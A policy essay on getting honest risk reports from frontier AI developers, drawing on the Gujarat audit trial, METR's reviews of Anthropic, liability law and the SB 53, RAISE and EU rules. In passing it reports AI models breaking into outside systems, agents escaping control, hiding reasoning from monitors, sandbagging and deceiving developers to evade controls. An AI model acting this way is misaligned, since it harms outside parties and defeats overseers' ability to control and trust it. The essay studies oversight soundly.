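The steady scale makes every developer's report slightly too low, whereas the threshold strongly biases reports on the models just above it, which are the ones it was meant to stop. An approver could tolerate reports that are all about one point too low, but a threshold that misses dangerous models across a 15-point range has largely failed.

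This would also have helped with the August report. If the same $300 million of obligations had phased in evenly between no acceleration and a doubling, the difference between 1.97 and 2 would have been worth $9 million to Anthropic, and the company would have had little reason to prefer "not yet two" to "about two".

The main cost falls on developers of less dangerous models. With the threshold, the developer of a model that scores 50 has no obligations, but at $3 million per point it has $150 million in obligations. Some of that spending would improve safety, and some would only delay useful products. An approver could reduce the waste by starting the scale at a higher score, but each point would then have to cost more, which would bring back some of the incentive to understate risk.

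Some models are also too dangerous to release under any conditions, so the scale needs to end in a full pause on release, but the approver can still make the last step smaller. If a pause costs $300 million and the obligations just below it already cost $240 million, a developer saves only $60 million by staying under the line. With the same fine and chance of detection, the range above the line in which a developer could profit from understating a model's risk shrinks from about 15 points to about 7.

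Banks understated their risk even though their capital requirements rise steadily with the risk they report. A steady scale removes the large reward for a tiny understatement, but someone outside the company must still be able to detect larger ones.

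## Outside reviewers, their access and who pays them

Outside reviewers can repeat a developer's understatement of risk instead of correcting it. If they see only the developer's evidence, their conclusions will reflect any selection in it, and if they need the developer's goodwill, they have a reason to soften bad news. Pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat had a severe version of the second problem until four economists and the state's environmental regulator tested a fix.

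### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court began requiring factories with a high potential to pollute to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor was supposed to visit three times a year, sample the air and water, and send the results to the factory and the regulator. On paper, the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

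*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. At the average price paid, many auditors can't have been taking all the required samples. The regulator thought the reports were too unreliable to use for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review.

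When other engineers measured the pollution again, they found that 29% of the auditors' readings had falsely put a factory within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, which was enough for the factory to pass. A very low figure might have made the regulator suspicious.

The trial covered 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat for two years. About half of them, chosen at random, kept the old system. The economists made four changes for the others:

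1. They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which covered the work and a modest profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

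Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report compliance falsely, which brought the share of false readings down from 29% to about 6%. The factories then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest ones made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. Honest audits might not have reduced pollution if the regulator had been unable or unwilling to act on them.

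In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and still found more truthful reporting under the new one. So the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

The economists introduced the four changes as a package, so the trial can't show which mattered most or whether three would have been enough. Pay for accuracy came a year after the rest, and Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that it helped further, though not from random assignment. They argue that the changes depend on each other, which is plausible, but the trial didn't test it. Without repeat measurements, a well-paid auditor could still take a bribe. If factories could choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business, even with some checks. And assigning auditors at random wouldn't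 help much if the fee were too low to pay for the samples.

The new system also did nothing about missing audits. In both groups, roughly three factories in ten submitted no report in a given year.

### What carries over to AI

Pollution is easier to audit than a model's dangerous abilities, because engineers with the same equipment should get similar readings from the same chimney, while competent teams can get very different results from the same model. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, the chief policy officer of Hugging Face, said in October 2026 that inconsistent methods make evaluations hard to compare, and that repeating a test may require access to the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. An evaluator who tests only the model may also miss what it can do with better surrounding software.

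Repeating tests would still be useful, but choosing them only at random works poorly when approval depends on a threshold. Suppose a reviewer repeats a randomly chosen fifth of a developer's tests. If the developer has understated the risk in ten results, the reviewer has an 89% chance of repeating at least one of those tests. If it has understated only the result that decides the release, the chance is 20%. The reviewer should therefore always repeat tests with results just below the threshold, where the false readings in Gujarat clustered, and choose the others at random so that a developer can't escape checks by reporting results slightly further below it.

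Gujarat also had dozens of certified audit firms to assign, whereas very few organisations can assess whether a frontier model might escape human control. AI evaluators need access to unreleased models and internal records. The developer decides who gets that access, which may matter more to an evaluator than money. Even an unpaid evaluator could therefore benefit from a reputation for leniency.

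### METR's early reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that raises money from donors, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports repeatedly since 2025, so its work is the best available record of how the relationship between an outside reviewer and an AI company develops.

The first review covered the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would carry out sabotage. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that METR staff read the unredacted report and a draft critique by a team inside Anthropic. They also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, such as that it hadn't trained the model to conceal an ability. To check Anthropic's answers, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them. It interviewed only one before publication and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. Anthropic could review the text under a nondisclosure agreement, but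 made no changes. METR agreed that the risk was very low.

Anthropic had indicated in one of its answers that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model that is penalised for writing down bad intentions may learn to hide them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The company hadn't looked hard enough until METR asked, but nothing suggests that its first answer was dishonest.

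Something similar happened in August 2026, when preparing records for an outside reviewer exposed a gap in Anthropic's own search. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. While gathering transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the larger search that followed, which covered about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

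In early 2026 METR reviewed a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had removed five passages from the public version, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR read all five and thought that publishing them would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without helping the public learn much about the risk. Anthropic could also veto the whole review. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic didn't use the veto, and METR's only change was to reword one minor criticism to reveal less about how the company had trained the model.

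METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". However, it objected that Anthropic's main evidence for the limits of the model's abilities was a survey of 16 employees. It also admitted that it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Nobody deciding whether to release the model could have had that evidence. A review that begins after release can improve the next report, but it can't prevent the release.

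For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they used internally. They let METR test internal models and read the models' reasoning. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control over the public report.

### Low risk because the models were limited

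In October 2026 Jurkovic and colleagues published METR's review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report. The review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could again veto or redact the review and did neither, although METR made minor changes to wording and clarity after the company commented.

The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. Anthropic had withheld some examples from the public version. After seeing them, the reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and they were able to report this without publishing the examples.

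The reason for a low rating matters because limited ability protects only until models become more capable. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe. The overall risk is 1 in 10,000. If the next model's greater ability raises the second figure to 1 in 10, the overall risk becomes 1 in 100, even though the evidence about alignment is no worse. An approver should therefore apply METR's conclusion only to the models it covered.

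METR has reviewed sections of Anthropic's reports at least five times, and each time it agreed with the overall risk rating. Outsiders can learn very little from this about METR's independence. If the ratings were correct, an independent reviewer might have agreed 95% of the time, and one that only wanted to please Anthropic would have agreed every time. After five agreements, someone who started at a 50% chance that METR only wants to please Anthropic should raise it to just 56%. METR's criticisms are better evidence in its favour, because a reviewer trying to please its client probably wouldn't call the client's report far from adequate. METR's independence will be tested most when it thinks a model is too dangerous and Anthropic disagrees.

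### What Anthropic redacted in November

METR had much more access for its two publications of 5 November, on whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its review of the August report, METR used this access to question Anthropic's public claim that the speed-up was "not yet" twofold, because one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

Greater access also exposed METR to more confidential information. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and in the longer assessment it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and state whether its findings depended on that material. METR also included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

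This is better than an unmarked gap, because readers know that the evidence exists and that an outsider has seen it. But they can't judge whether METR interpreted it well. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about what it showed overall. Other outside experts would have been particularly useful here, but the redactions prevented most of them from contributing.

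### Evaluators inside the company

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. The team members are embedded evaluators, meaning outside assessors who work inside the company. EconoTimes reported that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. They can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do. Anthropic can't veto their findings and can require redactions only in categories agreed beforehand, but it decides whether something falls into one of them.

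Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company wants independent evaluators. Anthropic wants to be accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything relevant to them, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. The evaluators are supposed to close the gap between what the company knows and what outsiders know. Anthropic's criteria for independence include holding no equity in the company. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

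An embedded evaluator is better placed than a reader of reports to notice weak testing. A report from the careless developer in the earlier example would contain nothing false, but an evaluator in the office could see how lightly the staff had tested, and could see it before the release if the company brought them in early enough.

Other companies have made less specific promises. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September, companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported.

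If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the system will resemble the old one in Gujarat. The auditors won't necessarily lie, since they may have stronger professional standards and more to lose from a scandal than a small audit firm in Surat. But Gujarat's auditors were certified and could lose their licences, and that wasn't enough to keep them honest. The deadline also leaves the companies only four weeks to find people with rare skills.

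### The case against METR as a check

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR isn't independent enough, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. Gyges wrote this in September, after Dario Amodei had committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have a conflict of interest, and thinks the standards for accountants might require METR to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic.

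Disclosing these ties lets readers take them into account, but doesn't remove them. METR could keep staff with close friends or partners at a company out of that company's reviews. A much stricter rule would exclude many of the people who understand these models, because AI safety is a small field and many of them know each other. An approver could rely on METR for technical expertise and ask reviewers from outside the field to look for assumptions that everyone in it shares.

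The objection about staff is also fair, given how much there is to examine. If six people each read 100 transcripts a day, they would need about 2,200 years to read the 481 million that Anthropic searched. Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million that its first scan had flagged. Embedded evaluators will have to rely on AI in the same way, and it would be awkward if their only tool were a model made by the company they were checking. METR staff have argued that companies' reluctance to share information is a bigger obstacle than METR's size, but that argument is less convincing now that Anthropic has opened its offices to them.

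Neither reply addresses Anthropic's ability to end the arrangement. A bank can't dismiss its government supervisor after a bad report. METR has some protection because Anthropic would attract suspicion if it dismissed METR just after a damaging finding, but Anthropic could also let the agreement lapse quietly or restrict access gradually. METR itself has warned against assuming that it officially oversees AI companies. The critics seem to be right that METR can inform an approver but can't replace one.

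### Why Cotra wants the evidence published

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks much of the discussion about auditors is premature. An auditor checks claims against an accepted standard, but there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A model may do well on an alignment test only because its training taught it to pass such tests. Companies' claims about the risk are also too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra, writing personally and not for METR, would prefer that outside investigators form their own hypotheses, produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible.

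Cotra expects this to help in three ways. Companies could learn each other's safety methods in enough detail to copy them, which is hard for competitors to arrange privately. Scientists outside the industry, who would suffer from a catastrophe but gain less from fast progress, could help decide what counts as safe enough. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. Outsiders wouldn't have to rely on METR's judgement, only on its honesty about what it saw.

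The last benefit directly addresses the worry about METR's social ties. But in the November assessment, six weeks after Cotra wrote, readers had to rely on METR's judgement for the most important evidence. Cotra had acknowledged that trade secrets and limited staff would prevent complete transparency. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, for example, included an appendix on its methods but not the prompts or code it had used.

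Publishing everything could also make companies less candid. If METR had been obliged to publish the private version of the August report, Anthropic might have worded it as reassuringly as the public one. A reasonable compromise is to publish the tests and their results but keep internal discussions confidential, as long as the reviewer is free to say publicly that the public version is misleading. METR did roughly this in November.

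### A simulated market for AI evaluation

Evaluator capture occurs when an evaluator comes to serve the companies it evaluates instead of the people who rely on its findings. There is little direct evidence about it in AI. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) discusses the conflict of interest that arises when evaluators take money from AI developers, and presents a simulation that could eventually help study it.

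The simulation has six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, a media outlet, four kinds of funder and 51 groups of customers. In each of 40 simulated months, developers divide their budgets between research, safety and their products. They don't know exactly which abilities each benchmark rewards, but they learn from their scores and invest accordingly. Customers choose a model partly by its scores, but their satisfaction depends on its true abilities. Either language models or fixed rules make the organisations' decisions, depending on the run.

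Dave and colleagues tested whether evaluators should keep their questions and scoring weights secret. Secrecy brought scores closer to customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened the gap on a few. An approver that hides its test questions to stop developers from preparing for them should therefore check that the scores have become more informative.

The experiment didn't vary who paid the evaluator, so it can't show whether payment leads to leniency. Dave and colleagues also chose many of the simulation's features by hand and present it as a source of hypotheses rather than predictions. The Gujarat trial is much stronger evidence about capture, even though it comes from a different industry.

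### Who selects, who pays, who sees and who publishes

The table compares four arrangements from this section with a hypothetical version of the Gujarat reform for AI.

| Arrangement | Who selects the reviewer | Who pays | What the reviewer may see | Who may stop publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old Gujarat audits | The factory | The factory | The site, on three visits a year | Not public; the regulator gets the report |
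| Reformed Gujarat audits | A lottery | A central pool | The same | The same |
| METR's reviews of March and October 2026 | Anthropic | METR's donors | The unredacted report and, in March, further answers | Anthropic |
| METR staff inside Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors, with Anthropic supplying offices and equipment | Nearly what Anthropic's risk staff see | Nobody, but Anthropic can redact |
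| A pool for AI | A lottery among qualified teams | A levy on all developers | Whatever the company's risk staff see | Nobody, with an outsider settling disputes over redactions |

The embedded arrangement gives evaluators better access and more freedom to publish than the earlier reviews did. But the developer still chooses the evaluators, as in the old Gujarat system, where this made leniency profitable.

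Paying for a pool of reviewers would be fairly easy. If a reviewer costs $500,000 a year, a team of six costs $3 million, or 1% of the $300 million that a single approval was worth in the earlier examples. Selection is harder, because a lottery needs several qualified teams and each new team would need months to learn how a company works. Every team would also learn secrets that its next client could use. While there are so few evaluators, it might be more practical for a regulator to choose one for a fixed term of two or three years, during which the company can't dismiss it or reduce its access. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

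Removing the developer's veto should do little harm, since Anthropic didn't use it in either review in the table. Redactions are harder to deal with because some are justified, but a company that decides for itself what is sensitive can hide embarrassing results as well as real secrets. Someone with no stake in the release, such as a security-cleared expert both sides accept, could read the disputed passages and decide what to redact.

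## Penalties, liability and protection for honest reporting

Better reviewers are more likely to catch an understatement, but that deters a developer only if getting caught is expensive. In the earlier example, a company gained $250 million by understating its model's risk, so with a 10% chance of detection, the penalty had to exceed $2.5 billion to deter it.

A law can penalise a developer for reporting a high risk estimate, for reporting a false one or for failing to look for risks. Penalties for false reports and for failing to look encourage honesty, but penalties for high estimates discourage it. An approval gate can't entirely avoid penalising high estimates, because its purpose is to stop dangerous models.

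### When the harm is larger than the company

In 1986 Steven Shavell analysed what he called the judgment-proof problem, in which a company takes too little care because it couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause.

The same company is worth $500 billion, and its model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $10 trillion of harm. For $40 million it could build safeguards that halve the chance, which would save society $500 million on average. If the company is liable for any harm it causes (strict liability), the safeguards save it only $25 million on average, so it doesn't build them. If it is liable only for carelessness (negligence), a court may decide that a company with these safeguards was careful and owes nothing. If so, building them saves the company its entire expected loss of $50 million, so it spends the $40 million.

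Negligence liability works better in this case, but a company still has no financial reason to accept a $300 million delay to avoid an expected loss of $50 million. The threat of a fine for a false report can give it one, provided that the regulator discovers the understatement before the disaster, while the company is still solvent and can pay a $2.5 billion fine.

### Insurance and near misses

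Shavell also considered insurance. A company that can't pay for all the harm it causes has little reason to buy full cover, because part of the premium would go towards losses that its victims would otherwise bear. If a government made cover compulsory, insurers would have their own money at stake and could refuse to cover a model until their engineers had tested it. But a developer would also have a reason to understate risk to its insurer, since a lower estimate would mean a lower premium.

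Insurers can't pay for everything either. If they put up another $500 billion, the expected payment to victims would rise from $50 million to $100 million, which is still only a tenth of the expected harm. The American nuclear industry has the same problem. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for a radiological accident at the most insurance the industry can get. Victims can expect quick compensation up to the cap, but an accident could do much more damage.

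The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts charge developers for near misses. If carelessness caused a small accident that could have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. In the example, $950 million of the expected harm falls on other people. If 1% of releases lead to a near miss, the court would have to add $95 billion in damages each time, which the company could pay.

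However, the court would need to know the chance of catastrophe, which is the number in dispute. If it thought the chance was 1 in 100,000, it would add only $9.5 billion. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, so a near miss that did $10 million of damage would usually support less than $100 million in punitive damages. Heavy damages would also give developers a reason to hide near misses, particularly those with no outside victim to notice them.

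### A lower price for confessing

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 how a regulator can reward confession without weakening deterrence. A company that breaks a rule expects to pay the fine multiplied by the chance of detection. The regulator offers to charge that amount to any company that reports itself. With a $2.5 billion fine and a 10% chance of detection, a company that confesses pays $250 million, or slightly less to make confessing attractive. A company deciding whether to break the rule faces the same expected cost as before, but the regulator no longer has to investigate those that confess. The regulator may also hear about a dangerous model in time to restrict it.

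The offer has to end as soon as a company learns that it is under suspicion. Suppose the company always gets a warning, such as a journalist's question or an official letter, before the regulator catches it. It could then keep quiet and confess only if warned, which would happen one time in ten, and its expected cost would fall from $250 million to $25 million.

A developer that confesses to understating a model's risk may also lose the gains it still expects from doing so. Suppose an early release is worth $300 million, leaving aside the developer's own losses from an accident, and half of that is still to come when it considers confessing. If the approver would withdraw the model, the developer would lose $150 million, so it would confess only if the charge for confessing were below $100 million. It could even plan from the start to earn the first $150 million and then pay just under $100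 million to confess.

The regulator can prevent this by raising the fine for companies that don't confess. If that fine is $5 billion, the expected fine is $500 million. A $300 million charge for confessing would then still persuade companies to confess halfway through, and would make the plan unprofitable.

Private lawsuits complicate the calculation further, because a confession gives victims evidence. Kaplow and Shavell also assume that the offender knows it has broken the rule, so leniency does little to influence a developer that avoided finding out whether it had.

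### What aviation protects

The US aviation regulator, the FAA, goes further and waives some penalties for people who report their mistakes. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly avoided the same accident, but United had warned only its own pilots. The FAA then set up a reporting scheme. Pilots had little reason to trust the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which had no such power, took over collecting the reports.

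The Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others. NASA removes the names before it shares a report, and the FAA may not use a report to punish the person who filed it. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension for anyone who filed a report within ten days.

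This protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, and NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names attached. The waiver also doesn't apply to someone whose conduct shows a lack of competence or qualifications, or to anyone the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years.

A similar scheme for AI would therefore exclude most understatement, because the people responsible know or suspect that the estimate is too low. It would protect a tester who discovered that the team had accidentally left out chain-of-thought prompting, but not an executive who had decided to leave it out. That limit seems right. Protected reporting would mostly help correct honest errors, which can also be dangerous.

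Anonymity would be harder to provide in AI than for pilots, who number in the hundreds of thousands, because only a few teams could have written a report about an unreleased model with unusual abilities. Reporting also helps only if someone acts on the reports. Several American pilots used the aviation reporting system to complain about the Boeing 737 MAX between its two crashes, but the aircraft stayed in service during that time.

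### Why companies avoid written warnings

Employees can't report a problem that nobody has recorded or investigated, and fear of lawsuits discourages companies from doing either. Casper and colleagues quote advice from a legal website about an engineer who emails a supervisor about a possible design fault. The engineer may think the email helps the company, but it could later help a victim win in court.

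They cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a case about the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could rupture in a rear-end collision. The jury saw evidence that Ford had learned of the danger from its own crash tests, and it awarded $125 million in punitive damages. The judge cut that to $3.5 million, and an appeals court upheld the result in 1981.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach raises a similar problem. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. A company that had never measured its models' hacking abilities would be harder to accuse of knowing about them. The allegations may be right, but other developers could conclude that careful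 testing creates evidence against them.

Choosing not to test for a danger is only a partial defence, though. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 case in which a tugboat operator breached its duty of care because the boat had no working radio receiver. Few tugs had one, but a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. A court could apply the same reasoning to a developer that skipped an inexpensive test, but only after an accident, and the victim might have to prove that the test would have revealed the danger.

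### Compulsory records and safe harbours

Casper and colleagues argue that governments should require developers to keep records of their risk assessments, security measures and serious incidents, and to give the authorities unredacted copies. Courts could compare a defendant's records with those of similar companies, so having very few records could itself count against a developer.

They distinguish rules about how developers work from limits on what they may build. Uncertainty about AI risks can be a reason to delay the limits, but it makes record-keeping more urgent. They acknowledge that the records might lead to lawsuits or stricter rules, but argue that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded people, and that a democratic society shouldn't need protection from such evidence.

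That is a good reason for the public to want the records, but it doesn't give staff a reason to write them honestly. A company could fill in every form with carefully worded but uninformative text. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, which found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge alongside formal compliance. Compulsory records would work better if they included raw test results, which are harder to make vague.

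A safe harbour, meaning legal protection for companies that meet certain conditions, could reward developers for candour. Kierans and colleagues suggest that a federal body certify developers that keep good safety records, and that certified developers get a cap on their liability. In the example, a cap of $50 billion would cut the company's expected loss from $50 million to $5 million. The cap would remove little deterrence, because liability covers only 5% of the expected harm even without it. But the certificate's value would give developers a new reason to look safe to the certifier.

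A narrower safe harbour would still let victims sue, but they couldn't use a compulsory risk assessment to prove fault unless the developer had deliberately falsified it. US federal courts already have a similar rule that stops victims from using a company's later improvement to a product as proof that the company was negligent before. The drawback of such a safe harbour is that some people with good claims would lose their best evidence.

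### California's SB 53

As of December 2026, three laws bear most directly on what frontier developers report. They differ in what they penalise.

| Law | What happens after a high estimate | Is a false estimate punishable? | Is a failure to look punishable? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Whatever the developer's own framework requires | Yes, unless it was reasonable and made in good faith | Only if the developer's framework promised the test | $1 million per violation |
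| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No general need for approval | Yes | Mainly through the required safety plan | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | The Commission may restrict the model | Yes, including negligent errors | Yes | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's law applies most strictly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a summary of their risk assessments by the time they release a model. They may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in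 damage, in a single incident.

The penalty is far too small to make a false statement unprofitable. With a 10% chance of detection, a company that gains $250 million from one false statement faces an expected fine of at most $100,000. According to a bill analysis for the California Legislature, an earlier version set the maximum fine at $10 million, but even that would have raised the expected fine to only $1 million.

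It is also hard to prove that an estimate is false. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that SB 53 and the EU rules call for risk assessments but mostly leave the methods undefined. If experts can't agree on a method, a company can usually defend a low estimate as reasonable. A prosecutor would find it easier to prove a factual lie, such as a claim that the company ran a test when it didn't.

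A reader of *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* objected that a ban on false statements encourages companies to say nothing about catastrophic risk. This is a fair concern about interviews and blog posts, where companies can legally stay silent, but it applies less to risk assessments, because large developers have to publish summaries of those. The exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith should also reassure honest companies.

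SB 53 only indirectly punishes a developer for failing to look for risks. A developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, but it chooses what the framework promises. In *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reported a complaint from the Midas Project, a watchdog group. OpenAI had promised in its framework to give each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. The group found no tiers for Astra or two earlier releases, and alleged at least three violations. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied.

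If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which might at least embarrass it into publishing the tiers. But other companies may respond by promising less in their frameworks. They can also change a framework after a problem arises, as long as they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

The law's reporting rules have gaps too. Developers must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, but most kinds of incident count only if they cause death, injury or catastrophic harm. An incident also counts if a model deceives its developer to evade the developer's controls and this materially increases catastrophic risk. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the OpenAI hack. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California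 to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the hack.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the idea behind SB 53 as letting companies design their own risk management while government bodies check their claims. But the statute gives no official the power to test a model, which limits that checking. The caption of the Attorney General's suit over the Hugging Face breach cites much older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

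### Who may blow the whistle

SB 53 may encourage honest reporting more by protecting employees than by fining developers, because employees can make dishonesty more likely to be detected at little public expense. Raising the chance of detection from 1% to 10% would cut the fine needed for deterrence by 90%.

The law protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company is violating the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also have an internal channel for anonymous reports,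 and must generally share those reports with directors every quarter.

An older law protects other employees who report illegal conduct. But an engineer outside the safety team who reports a serious danger that breaks no law has a weaker claim. Legislators also removed contractors from the new protections, although contractors may do some of the testing.

SB 53 doesn't pay whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. Even if California paid 30% of SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million, the reward would be $300,000, which many AI researchers earn in less than a year. A reward large enough to make up for losing a career would require a much larger fine.

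### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Legislators amended it to resemble California's law. They cut the maximum fines by 90%, leaving $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for any later one (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). The law also prohibits false or misleading statements (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

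New York is stricter on timing, giving developers 72 hours to report an incident. But according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final version has no outside audits or whistleblower protection. The law's most promising feature is a new state office that can make rules. If the office can specify how developers must test, and not just what they must publish, it could become much easier to punish developers for failing to look for risks.

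### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act has the strongest penalties of the three laws. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, gives the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, or refuses it access to a model. Because negligence is enough, the Commission doesn't have to prove that a provider knew its risk estimate was too low.

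The Act's voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025, gives companies one way to comply. A developer that signs the safety chapter agrees to give the Commission's AI Office a model report, normally by the time it releases a model. The report explains how the developer assessed the risks and why it considers them acceptable. The Code also addresses weak elicitation by requiring signatories to try to avoid underestimating what a model can do, including when the model might underperform on purpose. A developer could still comply half-heartedly, but officials would have a standard for judging its work.

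The Commission can check a developer's claims by testing the model itself or appointing independent experts to do so. It can do this if the information it receives is insufficient or if it needs to investigate a serious risk. SB 53 lacks this power. How much the power helps will depend on whether the Commission can hire people who are good enough at elicitation, and whether it tests models before much harm can happen.

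For a company with $50 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion. That is enough to deter a $250 million gain only if the chance of detection is above about 17%. If the Commission usually imposed half the maximum, the chance would have to be above 33%. Turnover is also a poor measure of the danger. A young company with $400 million in turnover and an equally dangerous model could be fined at most €15 million.

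The Commission can also restrict or withdraw a model. If a fifth of the larger company's turnover comes from Europe, losing that market for six months would cost it $5 billion in sales, so this threat may worry it more than a fine. But the Commission could also restrict or withdraw the model of a developer that honestly reports an unacceptable risk. The threat encourages honesty only if developers expect gentler treatment when they report a danger themselves, for example a shorter restriction or help fixing the problem.

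European whistleblower rules have also covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026. Unlike California's new protections, they extend to contractors.

### Amodei's proposal for a government gate

None of these laws makes developers wait for permission before every release. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed something much closer to that in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He wants companies to assess risk whenever they begin training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would then test the models. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes him as saying that the government should be able to block releases, internal use and training that pose "an unacceptable risk to the public". A defined administrative process would guard against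 arbitrary decisions.

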